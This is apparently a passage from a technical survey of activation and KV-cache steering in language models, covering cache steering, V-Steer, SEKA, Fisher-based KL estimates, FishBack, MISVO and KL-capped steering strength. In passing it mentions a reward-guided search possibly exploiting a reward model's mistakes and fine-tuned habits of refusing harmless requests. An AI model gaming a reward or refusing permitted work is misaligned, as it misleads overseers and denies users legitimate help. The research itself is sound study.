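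Across all six models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, cache steering beat the original model in 20 of 24 comparisons when the models always picked the most likely token. The largest gain was 5.0 points and the largest loss 1.5. Cache steering beat hidden-state steering in 19 comparisons, but the one-line prompt in only 13. When the models sampled their answers at random, it beat the original in 14 of 24 cases and lost to it in five of the six GSM8K comparisons.

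Belitsky and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B on harder questions. On part of the MATH benchmark, cache steering raised accuracy from 66.2 to 73.6 per cent, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cache steering and the prompt both raised accuracy from 40.4 to 45.0 per cent.

An experiment by Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, offers a likely reason why editing one token has so much effect. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks, ran prompts through the fine-tuned versions, and had the original models write answers from the resulting caches. Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly carried over, but skills such as extracting records into a structured format mostly did not. Much of the effect came from a few tokens that are the same in every prompt, including the last one before the answer,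 which is roughly where cache steering makes its edit. Cache steering also affected habits more than skills, since it changed how the models answered much more than how often they were right.

### Does a single edit avoid compounding?

Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache steering is more stable than adding a vector to hidden states at every token. A vector added at one layer passes through all later layers, where another addition can build on it, and the method adds another vector at the next token. Stored keys and values are fixed, so changing a token's value at layer 5 does not alter its stored value at layer 6. Cache steering can therefore edit every layer without one edit changing another.

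This is true of the stored entries, but the edit still changes the hidden states of tokens that attend to them. At layer 5, for example, a new token picks up part of the edited value. Its hidden state carries that change to layer 6, where the token attends to another edited value, and so on to the top of the model. The model then computes the new token's keys and values from these altered hidden states and caches them, and later tokens attend to them along with the original edit. So effects can still accumulate across layers and over time, even though no new vector is added at each step.

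The stability experiments cover one model, Llama-3.2-1B, on ARC-Challenge, where it scored 53.7 per cent without steering. Changing c_k between 0 and 0.4 made little difference, and the best result was 56.4 per cent. With c_v between 1 and 10, accuracy peaked at 55.0 per cent and fell below 52, worse than without steering, once c_v passed 8. The curve is fairly flat, but even the best settings gained only one to three points. The best c_v varied by task, from 1 to 3 on GSM8K and from 4 to 10 on the other benchmarks.

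A single edit can also be too strong. Belitsky and colleagues made separate vectors for five styles of reasoning and tried each on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. For three styles, the edit worked in at least 90 per cent of answers. For a style that opens with "Strategy:", about half of the answers repeated that word in a loop. The researchers suspected the edit was too strong, because they had not tuned its strength for each style.

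Belitsky and colleagues report neither KL divergence nor perplexity, so their experiments don't show how close the output stayed to the original. The length of the answers suggests that it changed a lot. On average, Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from 156 to 297 tokens, and the smallest model's grew fourfold. The edit was meant to produce longer answers, but the increase shows that a single edit doesn't necessarily have a small effect. Accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of the text, because the scoring program forced the model to choose a letter whenever the program couldn't find an answer. To limit this problem, the researchers discarded runs in which the forced choices had raised accuracy a lot.

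The speed advantage is much clearer. Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the original model, while hidden-state steering took about 15.

### Scaling values to give one instruction priority

V-Steer, the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), edits values by multiplying them. It is for prompts in which the system message and the user give conflicting instructions, such as "answer in English" and "answer in French". Models are supposed to obey the system message but often follow the user instead.

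V-Steer first runs the prompt and finds the most likely first token of the answer. For each attention head, it calculates how much the system's instruction and the user's instruction each add to that token's logit. Where the user's instruction adds more, it multiplies the head's cached values for the system's instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's instruction by 0.25. It leaves the other heads unchanged. The model then uses the edited cache to generate the whole answer.

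Multiplying a value by m has the same effect on the output as multiplying the token's attention weight by m without rescaling the weights to sum to one. In the earlier example, multiplying the third value by e would give effective weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.544. These are in the same proportions as after the key edit, but they sum to 1.344, so the head's output is 34 per cent longer than after that edit. The other tokens keep their original weights, but the output can be up to 3.5 times its usual size in a head that attends only to the system's instruction.

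On a benchmark of simple instruction conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message 6.8 per cent of the time without V-Steer and 83.5 per cent with it. Across three models and several kinds of prompt, V-Steer raised this rate from below 18 per cent to between 70 and 92 per cent. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message never raised the rate above 32 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues also checked for side effects. Editing every head gained less than half a point on the same simple conflicts, but raised the share of answers that collapsed into repetition from 0.02 to 0.29 per cent. They also tested prompts where the two instructions agree, so steering should ideally change nothing. The average score fell from 55.6 to 53.6, and scores on two tests of resistance to attacks fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points.

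Zeng and colleagues used a cruder version for ordinary exam questions, which contain no conflicting instructions. It boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. MMLU accuracy fell from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent, as might be expected when the question is in the user message. Suppressing the user message's values by a quarter instead of three quarters limited the loss to 1.9 points, while obedience on the simple conflicts still reached 60.6 per cent.

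In their tests, very large edit strengths made the model's text too garbled to comply with anything, including attempts to hijack it. This made its score for resisting those attempts misleadingly high.

### Adding to values and leaving keys alone

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) first added steering vectors to both keys and values, but only 27 per cent of the output was coherent at a strength of 1. Pustovit blames rotary encoding, because adding keys rotated for different positions produces a meaningless mixture. The later experiments therefore edited only the values.

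The experiment used 30 pairs of code examples, each with one example that was careful about errors and one that was sloppy. Pustovit subtracted the cached values of the sloppy examples from those of the careful ones and added a multiple of the difference to a fresh cache. The models then wrote code for 15 tasks, and a program scored the code from 0 to 9 by checking for defensive patterns such as error handling. Coherence here means the share of answers that are valid code.

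| Strength | Score, Qwen3-8B | Score, Llama-3.1-8B | Coherence, Qwen3-8B | Coherence, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.93 | 20% | 100% |
| 5.0 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 27% | 93% |

With so few tasks, small differences in the table mean little. But the drop in Qwen3-8B's score between strengths 2 and 3 is too large to be noise, so a one-time value edit can also fail abruptly. Putting the examples in the prompt as text scored higher than steering at any strength, with 3.67 for Qwen and 3.80 for Llama.

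Editing only the middle third of the layers produced most of the effect. On Qwen, editing the middle 12 of 36 layers gave 1.93, the same as editing all of them. On Llama, editing the middle 11 of 32 gave 2.27, or about 80 per cent of the full gain. Editing only the last third had almost no effect on either model.

Steering that produces valid code can still harm the model's other abilities. In another test on Qwen, Pustovit loaded the facts needed to answer 200 questions into the cache and added a vector for formal style to the middle layers' values. Accuracy was 72.5 per cent without steering and 73.0 at a strength of 0.7. It fell to 67.0 at 1, 55.0 at 1.5 and 40.5 at 2, the strength that had worked best for code.

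Pustovit also claims, without proof, that no text could produce the edited cache. The earlier counting argument about hidden states makes this plausible for caches too, but again only for exact matches.

### Editing keys without breaking the text

Other work suggests that keys can be edited, though with difficulty. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes additive key edits that changed the model's answers even when the added direction was random, so the effect could not be specific to the intended feature. The paper instead undoes the rotation, turns the key towards the chosen direction and keeps its length the same. Keeping the length fixed limits how far scores can move, since a longer key increases the magnitude of every score.

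Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit keys to make a model pay more attention to a passage the user has marked. Their method, SEKA, makes the change while the model is reading the prompt, before it computes attention. In simplified form, each marked token's key becomes

k′ = k + gPk

Here P is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key lying in certain directions, and g is the steering strength. The score changes by g(q · Pk)/√d. To find the directions, Li's team recorded the keys of the same passage when it was paired with relevant and irrelevant questions. They then used singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of a pattern they account for, and kept those most associated with relevance. They edited only heads whose keys differed clearly between the two cases.

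In one test, the model reads an outdated fact followed by a new one, then answers a question about them. With the new fact marked, SEKA raised the success rate on five Qwen3 and Gemma3 models from 38–55 per cent to 98–99 per cent. Putting asterisks around the new fact never raised it above 58 per cent. SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a 0.55-second run, while an older method that rewrites the attention weights added 1.03 seconds.

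However, the learned directions explain only part of the gain. On Qwen3-4B, random directions in the same selected heads raised success from 45.0 to 95.0 per cent, compared with 99.0 for the learned ones. A random projection keeps some of the original key, so adding it back tends to lengthen the key and amplify the attention scores the token already had. The choice of heads mattered more on a task of replacing every "he" and "she" with "they". Qwen3-4B scored 90.5 without steering and 93.3 with SEKA. With random directions, it scored 88.7 when they were applied in the selected heads and 37.0 when they were applied in all heads.

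It is also possible to leave the existing keys and values alone and add new ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, run a short reminder through the model and store its keys and values as extra entries at a few layers, with the keys left unrotated so that the reminder's distance from the current token doesn't matter. For one reminder, a selected head then produces

(1 − π) · original output + π · reminder's output

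where π is the share of attention that goes to the reminder. If π is small, the head's output stays close to the original.

Liu and colleagues tested this on personality traits, scoring each method by how far the target trait moved minus the average movement in the other traits. On questionnaires, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.78 with the added entries, 0.65 with a prompt and 0.19 with Contrastive Activation Addition. In free writing, the scores were −0.60, −0.52 and −0.87, so the other traits moved more on average than the target trait with every method.

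## How does a change inside the model become a change in its output?

Steering changes a model's hidden states, keys or values, but readers see only the resulting tokens. For small changes, a short formula predicts the KL divergence that a steering vector will cause in the output. It also explains why two vectors of the same length can affect the output very differently. The formula fails for large changes, and researchers have offered other explanations of what goes wrong in those cases.

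### Half the variance of the logit changes

The easiest case is a vector u added to the final hidden state, because only the output matrix W and the softmax come after it. The addition changes the logits by δ = Wu. If the original model gives token i the probability p_i, the steered model gives it

q_i = p_i · e^(δ_i) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_j · e^(δ_j) over all tokens, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of q_i/p_i is therefore δ_i − ln Z. Averaging it over the steered probabilities gives the exact divergence:

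KL(q‖p) = (average of δ under q) − ln Z

When the logit changes are small, the average of δ under q is roughly its average under p plus its variance under p, because steering has moved probability towards the tokens whose logits rose most. Meanwhile ln Z is roughly the average under p plus half that variance. Subtracting leaves

KL(q‖p) ≈ ½ Var_p(δ)

The variance measures how unequally steering changes the logits, weighting each token by its original probability. Raising every logit by the same amount gives a variance of zero, and it also leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

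Researchers usually write this result with the Fisher information matrix, F. In words, F is a table of how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to pushes on the hidden state. Combining it with a steering vector gives a single number. The number is large if the vector changes the balance between tokens the model considered likely, and close to zero if it hardly affects that balance. In symbols,

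F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

KL(q‖p) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

Entesari and colleagues derive this form and show that uᵀFu equals the variance of the logit changes. Because the formula has no term proportional to u, doubling a small steering vector quadruples the divergence. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence leaves this leading term unchanged, so their order matters only for larger changes.

Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and steering raises only the second logit, by c. The variance of the logit change under these probabilities is 0.2 · 0.8 · c² = 0.16c², and the formula takes half of this, which is 0.08c².

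| Rise in the second logit | Second token's new probability | Formula | KL(steered‖original) | KL(original‖steered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 2.42 |

The formula's value is about a sixth below the exact KL(steered‖original) for a rise of 0.5, about a third below it for a rise of 2, and above it for a rise of 5. This is because the formula uses only the variance at the original probabilities, while the exact divergence depends on the variance at every point between the original distribution and the steered one. That variance starts at 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16, rises to 0.25 when the token's probability reaches one half, then shrinks towards zero as the token becomes certain.

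The error can be much worse for rare tokens. If steering raises the logit of a token with probability 0.001 by 10, the token's probability becomes 0.96 and KL(steered‖original) is 6.4 nats, but the formula gives 0.05. A penalty based on the formula would therefore barely discourage steering that makes a very unlikely token very likely.

There is also a ceiling that holds at any strength. Entesari and colleagues prove that neither the true divergence nor the formula can exceed half the squared length of the logit change, ½‖Wu‖². In the example with a rise of 2, that ceiling is 2 nats, more than four times the true value. (Some methods choose the steering strength from a limit on KL, which makes the accuracy of such estimates important.)

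### Carrying the formula back to earlier layers

Most steering acts on middle layers, with many attention and feed-forward steps still to come. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the formula to these layers with the Jacobian J, a matrix of the rates at which the final hidden state responds to changes in an earlier one. A small change s at the earlier layer moves the final hidden state by about Js. Substituting this into the formula gives

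KL ≈ ½ sᵀGs, where G = JᵀHJ

H is the Fisher matrix for the final hidden state, written F above. Both J and H depend on the text so far, so the same steering vector can have a much larger effect after one prompt than after another.

G also makes it possible to look for the least disruptive way to steer. Wang and colleagues score a concept by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with a fixed direction β. At the earlier layer, the direction in which this score rises fastest is c = Jᵀβ. Among all changes that raise the score by a chosen amount ρ, the one with the smallest predicted KL is

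s = ρ · G⁻¹c / (cᵀG⁻¹c)

For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and changing the second causes 100 times as much divergence as changing the first by the same amount, so G has 1 and 100 on its diagonal. Suppose also that the concept score is the sum of the two numbers. Raising the score by 0.1 with equal changes, (0.05, 0.05), causes 0.126 nats of divergence. The best change, about (0.099, 0.001), causes 0.005 nats, which is 25 times less. If the score depended only on the first number, c would already point in the direction that causes the least divergence for a given increase in score, and the correction would make no difference.

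If changes of the same size disturbed the model's original behaviour equally in every direction, G would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the best change would point along c. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual steering methods make this assumption. Strictly speaking, though, a difference of average activations does not take this disturbance into account. It measures how hidden states differ between two sets of examples, and it is the best direction only if it is parallel to G⁻¹c.

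In real models, changes in some directions affect the output much more than changes in others. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers in each hidden state, but most of the sensitivity lies in the equivalent of about 18 directions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, most of it lay in the equivalent of three to six directions out of 4,096, although Wang and colleagues could only compute this within the 50 most sensitive directions.

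### What the FishBack experiments tested

The experiments covered three changes to English verbs: "run" to "runs", to "running" and to "ran". Each method steered the model until the changed forms made up 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the total probability of all the listed verb forms. Wang and colleagues then removed the listed forms, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and computed the KL divergence between the original and steered versions, which they call the off-target divergence.

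The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's off-target divergence to FishBack's, so a number above 1 favours FishBack. The results for the larger models cover only early and middle layers.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
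| FishBack with all directions costing the same | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five existing methods, chosen for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

Across the five existing methods, the median factors ranged from 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.8 to 3.6 on the two larger models. The version without the correction from G is the most informative comparison, because it is otherwise identical to FishBack. The Jacobian also matters. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* worked out the geometry of the final layer, but using that layer's matrix unchanged at earlier layers gave 1.4 to 3.6 times FishBack's off-target divergence on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, the difference was not statistically significant.

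About three quarters of the way up the larger models, FishBack lost most of its advantage, with only 1 of 18 comparisons still significant on Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 on Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to directions at that depth differing less in how much they affect the output. In line with their theory, the remaining gains on these layers came mostly where the concept lay along sensitive directions. GPT-2 Small did not show that pattern, and at its deepest layer the correlation had the opposite sign, which they leave unexplained.

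The direction they tested also differs from the one in the theorem, which can lie almost at right angles to c and would then require impractically large steps. They therefore fixed how far each step moved along c and used G only to choose the rest of the step. In a small artificial model, where they could compute the exact best direction, the theoretical direction matched it almost perfectly, even for steps far too large to guarantee an accurate KL estimate. So the formula can identify a good direction even when it estimates the divergence poorly.

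These concepts are narrow, because a position qualified only if the model's three most likely next tokens were all listed verb forms and together held at least 70 per cent of the probability. Finding a few hundred such positions for each verb change took a search of between 44,000 and 166,000 passages. The off-target measure excludes the listed forms, so it covers at most 30 per cent of the original probability and would miss an unwanted switch from "run" to "walks". The argument that connects the theorem to this measure also assumes that the listed forms hold only a small share of the probability, but here they held most of it.

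All the results concern a single next token, and the experiments did not test behaviours such as honesty or refusal. FishBack missed about a quarter to a third of its targets on Qwen3-8B, though the alternatives missed more. On the larger models, finding the directions for one position took as much computation as a few hundred partial runs of the model, so using FishBack at every token of a long answer would require a lot of computation.

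### From one token to a whole response

The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over beginnings that the *steered* model generates. Averaging over the original model's beginnings instead can give a very different total. Suppose steering changes the probabilities of two possible first tokens, A and B, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), a divergence of 0.37 nats. Suppose also that steering the second token produces a divergence of 1 nat after A but only 0.01 nats after B. The steered model generates A 90% of the time, so the second token adds 0.90 nats on average, for a total of 1.27. With beginnings from the original model, the second token would add 0.51 nats, for a total of 0.87.

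The divergence over a whole response is hard to minimise. Entesari and colleagues show that its gradient with respect to the steering vector at token t is the sum of two parts. The first is the direct effect on that token's probabilities, which the Fisher matrix gives with little extra computation. The second comes from the later tokens. If a choice at token t leads to passages where later steering causes more divergence, that extra divergence counts against the choice. Estimating this second part requires sampling many responses, and the estimates are noisy.

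Their method, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), leaves out the part from later tokens and uses the Fisher formula for the rest. It searches for a better response to one prompt at a time:

1. It starts with a separate steering vector u_t for each position in the response, all set to zero.
2. The model writes 16 or 32 responses with the current vectors added to its final hidden states, and an external program gives each response a reward.
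3. At each position, the method moves u_t in a direction g_t, which makes the tokens from better-than-average responses more likely, and pulls it back in proportion to the divergence it causes:

   u_t ← u_t + η(g_t − λF̄_t u_t)

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 16 or 32 rounds and returns the response with the highest reward from any round.

Here η is the step size, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and F̄_t is the average Fisher matrix at position t. The method estimates F̄_t from the first batch of responses and uses that estimate throughout. The vectors are still zero for that batch, so the responses come from the original model.

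Entesari and colleagues prove that the error in this simplified gradient shrinks with the square of the vectors' size, so for very small vectors the gradient is nearly right even for a whole response. But their bound contains the square root of the vocabulary size, which is about 316 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, as well as sums over earlier and later positions, so it guarantees little for vectors large enough to be useful. They also note that the bound does not limit how errors build up over many rounds.

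### Reward and divergence in MISVO's tests

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with choosing the best of an equal number of responses from the original model, and with AISP, an earlier method that tries random changes to the final hidden states and favours those that earn high rewards. On 500 prompts from a collection of human preferences, MISVO had the highest average reward on three of four models, and AISP had the highest on the fourth, Llama-3-8B. On 120 programming problems, MISVO raised the share of tests passed from 70.3 to 73.9 per cent on a 1.2-billion-parameter model and from 73.9 to 76.1 per cent on Gemma3-4B. On Llama-3-8B it tied with choosing the best response, at 73.3 per cent. They report that MISVO led in six of the seven comparisons, counting this tie as a lead.

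On the preference prompts, MISVO's responses were slightly less repetitive than the original model's best ones. Both scored about 0.65 for coherence (how closely a response's meaning matched the prompt), with a difference of no more than 0.02. On the programming problems, repetition was the same or slightly higher. These measures don't test whether the answers were true. On the preference prompts, the same reward model guided the search and scored the responses, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that model's mistakes.

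Entesari and colleagues also measured the divergence itself, on 100 of the preference prompts with the smallest model:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Steering with a penalty on KL itself | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Steering with a penalty on the vectors' length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 original responses | 8.89 | not measured |

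The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by about 70 per cent compared with no penalty, and the reward was slightly higher. The remaining 47.5 nats is still a large change. Choosing the best of 256 original responses came within 0.71 of MISVO's reward, with a divergence of at most ln 256, or about 5.5 nats. The figures in the table come from beginnings that the original model wrote, so they leave out the effect in the A and B example and could be too low or too high for the responses that MISVO writes.

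The comparison between penalties is also incomplete. The penalty on vector length kept the vectors so small that they had little effect. A weaker version might have earned more reward while still causing less divergence than MISVO. Testing this would require running each penalty at several weights and comparing rewards at equal KL.

On the smallest model, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and used 10.7 gigabytes of memory, while choosing the best of 256 responses from the original model took 24 seconds and used 3.7 gigabytes. On Gemma3-4B, MISVO took 167 seconds and choosing the best response took 79. In the time MISVO took, the original model could therefore have generated about twice as many responses to choose from.

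### What a theory of steering strength predicts

The formulas so far describe small changes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the effect of a mean-difference vector at every strength, but in a much simpler model. The model has no attention or feed-forward layers, and it stores one vector for each context and multiplies that vector by an output matrix. Every token belongs to exactly one concept, every context contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

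Under these assumptions, steering with strength α gives token z a probability proportional to

p(z) · e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log probability of token z after contexts that show the concept, minus its average after contexts that do not. Suppose three tokens start with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and have M values of 0, 1 and 2. At steering strength α = 1 their probabilities are about (0.35, 0.27, 0.37), and at α = 4 they are about (0.002, 0.035, 0.963). The second token's probability rises and then falls, while the third token's keeps rising. The theory predicts a rise and fall for most tokens and a continued rise for those with the highest M. Strong steering therefore tends to concentrate probability on a few words, even when many others would express the same concept.

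For the target concept as a whole, the theory predicts a probability that rises along an S-shaped curve. It also predicts that cross-entropy, the average surprise per token and the logarithm of perplexity, will grow near α = 0 as

½ · (average variance of M) · α²

This is the half-variance formula again. When a model has learned its data perfectly, the increase in cross-entropy on that data equals KL(original‖steered), averaged over contexts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always worsens overall performance, which follows under this assumption because any change to a perfect fit makes it worse. But real models are imperfect, and steering can improve their predictions on some texts, as a wedding vector did for sentences about weddings.

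The theory also covers full transformers. If steering adds αv at every position, αv dominates the hidden states when α is very large. The model rescales the final hidden state to a standard size before computing the logits, so only its direction affects them, and that direction approaches v. As α grows, the next-token probabilities therefore approach the same values for every prompt.

### How those predictions fared

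Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. The probabilities of single tokens mostly rose and fell as predicted, though words less clearly related to the concept appeared when steering acted on early layers. The published curves show the eight tokens that were most likely at very high steering strength, so they are not a random sample of the vocabulary. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at large strengths, as the theory predicts.

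The S-shaped curve was less reliable. For each of twelve prompts and each strength, a judge model checked whether 32 steered responses expressed the concept. Most curves had the predicted shape, but some dipped partway. One had an early peak where the steered model produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of that peak. The original instruction also required the judge to accept any related word, even in text that made no sense, so responses counted as expressing the concept can include gibberish.

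### Leaving the usual region

*Why Steering Works* offers a geometric explanation, which assumes that the hidden states for ordinary inputs lie on or near an "activation manifold", a region with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The later layers have learned to process states from this region, so they become less reliable as steering moves a state away from it. Weak steering mainly changes how strongly the model favours the target concept, while strong steering also damages its ability to do the task.

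The paper separates the two effects by comparing an answer that shows the concept with a matched answer that does not. *Preference* is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and *utility* is based on their sum. If the probabilities fall from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.009 and 0.001, the ratio rises from 3 to 9, so preference doubles from about 1.1 to 2.2, while the sum falls from 0.04 to 0.01. A lower sum does not always mean the model has lost ability, because it may now give more probability to a third answer that is just as good.

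The paper models the reliability of the later layers with a factor that falls as the steering strength m moves away from some best value m₀:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−r)

L and r control how fast D(m) falls, and all three numbers can differ between positive and negative steering. Utility follows D(m) alone. Preference follows the product of D(m) and a linear function of m, so it rises steadily at first and then flattens.

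Measurements on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B had roughly these shapes for both steering vectors and fine-tuned weights. Utility was usually highest near zero strength, though a small nonzero strength sometimes raised it. Most of the fitted curves explained more than 95 per cent of the variation. But a preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit to a smooth curve is weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

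In a harder test, the researchers fitted the curves to training examples and applied them unchanged to test examples, with mixed results. For mean-difference vectors on Gemma, the preference curve explained 99 per cent of the variation on questions about seeking power and 75 per cent on a set of ten general concepts. On questions about psychopathy, it did worse than always predicting the average. Utility curves for steering vectors usually fitted the test examples better, with one clear failure on Qwen.

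The paper also introduces a training method based on its account, SPLIT, which widens the gap between the two answers while keeping both likely. On Gemma, a vector trained this way scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for a mean-difference vector and 1.56 for the best other trained vector. This result supports training for preference and utility together, but doesn't show that distance from the usual region causes the damage.

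None of these experiments measured that distance. Researchers inferred it from the decline in the model's output, which it is supposed to explain. The theory of steering strength predicts a similar decline and levelling off without an activation manifold, because the steering vector eventually outweighs the prompt's influence. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how far steered states lie from ordinary ones and check whether that distance predicts the damage better than steering strength alone.

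## How can the size of an intervention be limited?

The steering strength α is a poor guide to how much steering will disturb a model, because the same value has different effects across prompts and models. Researchers have therefore tried limiting quantities more closely tied to this disturbance. Some limit the KL divergence between the steered and original next-token distributions. Others keep the hidden state's length fixed or cap how far it can go along the steering vector.

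### Choosing the strength from the KL divergence

A fixed strength is often wrong for part of a response. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered Mistral 7B towards Italian. When they steered only the first token, the model wrote "Due", Italian for "two", then treated it as an English word and continued in English. When they steered every token at a strength of 4, it wrote Italian words that made no sense together.

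Their method sets the strength afresh at each token:

1. The model computes the next-token distribution without steering, and again with a strength of 2.
2. The program takes the most likely tokens from each distribution, up to a total probability of 0.4 in the main experiments. It pools the two sets and rescales both distributions over the pool.
3. It computes KL(original‖steered) for the rescaled distributions and uses that number as the strength, with a maximum of 2:

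   α = min(KL, 2)

4. The model runs again with this strength, and the program picks the next token.

Under this rule, a divergence of 0.1 nats gives a strength of 0.1, and a divergence of 3 nats gives the maximum of 2. Steering is therefore strongest where it changes the output most, and the rule does not cap the divergence. The reasoning is that if strong steering would barely change the next token, the text is already going the right way. Once Mistral had written a few words in the chosen language, the strength usually fell close to zero, so in practice the rule limits how long steering lasts more than how much it changes any one token.

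Scalena and colleagues tested the rule by steering Mistral towards one of four languages and, at the same time, towards informal or unsafe answers. In most cases, the rule balanced the intended effect and perplexity better than steering only the first token, steering at a fixed strength or lowering the strength steadily. They tested only one model and had no human ratings of fluency. The method is slow because each token takes three runs of the model instead of one, plus another run for each additional property.

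Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, turned the idea into an actual cap. They steer agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions, using vectors computed from past successes and failures. From a list of candidate strengths, their program keeps the largest one for which

KL(original‖steered) ≤ ε

where ε is a limit chosen in advance. Testing the candidates took 130 milliseconds, nearly half of the 293 milliseconds before the agent began to write, and steering caused no measurable delay after that. These timings suggest that the program checks the divergence once, before the first token. If so, the limit applies to that token and nothing holds the later ones to it.

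On Qwen3-8B, this method raised the average score across four sets of agent tasks from 30.6 without steering to 36.3, while Contrastive Activation Addition lowered it to 22.8. The two methods also choose their vectors differently, so the gap does not show how much the cap contributed.

### What a limit per token adds up to

KL divergence adds up across tokens, so keeping KL(steered‖original) below 0.05 nats at every token still allows up to 10 nats over a 200-token response. That is enough for the steered model to always do something the original model does in only one response in 22,000.

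The strictness of a KL limit also depends on the order of the two distributions. Zhao's team put the original first, which is more lenient towards tokens that the original model would almost never choose. If a token's original probability is one in a million, a limit of 0.05 nats on KL(original‖steered) lets steering raise it to 4.9 per cent, whereas the same limit on KL(steered‖original) allows only about 0.6 per cent. If this happened at every position in a 200-token response, the response would contain about ten such tokens under the first limit and about one under the second.

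If the program did check every token, the per-token limits would add up to a bound on KL(original‖steered) for the whole response. This divergence is an average over texts that the original model would write. The limits would not bound KL(steered‖original), which is an average over the texts that users of the steered model see. When steering raises the one-in-a-million token to 4.9 per cent, KL(steered‖original) at that position is 0.48 nats, almost ten times the per-token limit.

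### A safe strength computed in advance

Checking the divergence while the model writes takes extra computation. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) instead calculate one strength beforehand and use it throughout. They wanted to shorten the long reasoning that some models write before answering. For 50 questions, they paired the model's own reasoning with a terse, mostly mathematical version written by GPT-4o. The steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states at the end of the short and long versions.

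They write the strength as γ and prove that

KL(original‖steered) ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼aLγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴

Here a is the rate at which the logits change when steering begins, and L limits how much that rate can change as the strength grows. The first term combines the half-variance formula with the fact that the variance of the logit changes is at most half their squared length. To choose γ, Azizi and colleagues find the value at which the first two terms sum to ε, then reduce it slightly to allow for the third. If a and L were both 0.2 and ε were 0.001, the first term alone would allow a strength of 0.32. Including the second would lower it to 0.28, and allowing for the third would lower it to 0.26.

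The limit ε was set to 0.001 nats per token, which is strict. Where the estimates of a and L hold, the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities can change by only about 9 per cent. But over 4,000 tokens of reasoning, the changes can add up to 4 nats.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than in the proof. Azizi's team estimate a as the median over 50 hidden states, so the logits respond faster than this estimate at about half of those states. Where they respond twice as fast, the first term is four times as large. The bound also covers only the change to the newest token's hidden state, but steering has already altered the cached keys and values of earlier tokens. Azizi's team do not report the divergence that their chosen strengths caused.

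Steering did shorten the reasoning a great deal, with almost no change in accuracy:

| Model | Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, steered | Tokens, original | Tokens, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 3,984 | 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.6% | 88.6% | 1,080 | 536 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 3,554 | 2,353 |
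| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.3% | 2,610 | 850 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 4,508 | 2,222 |
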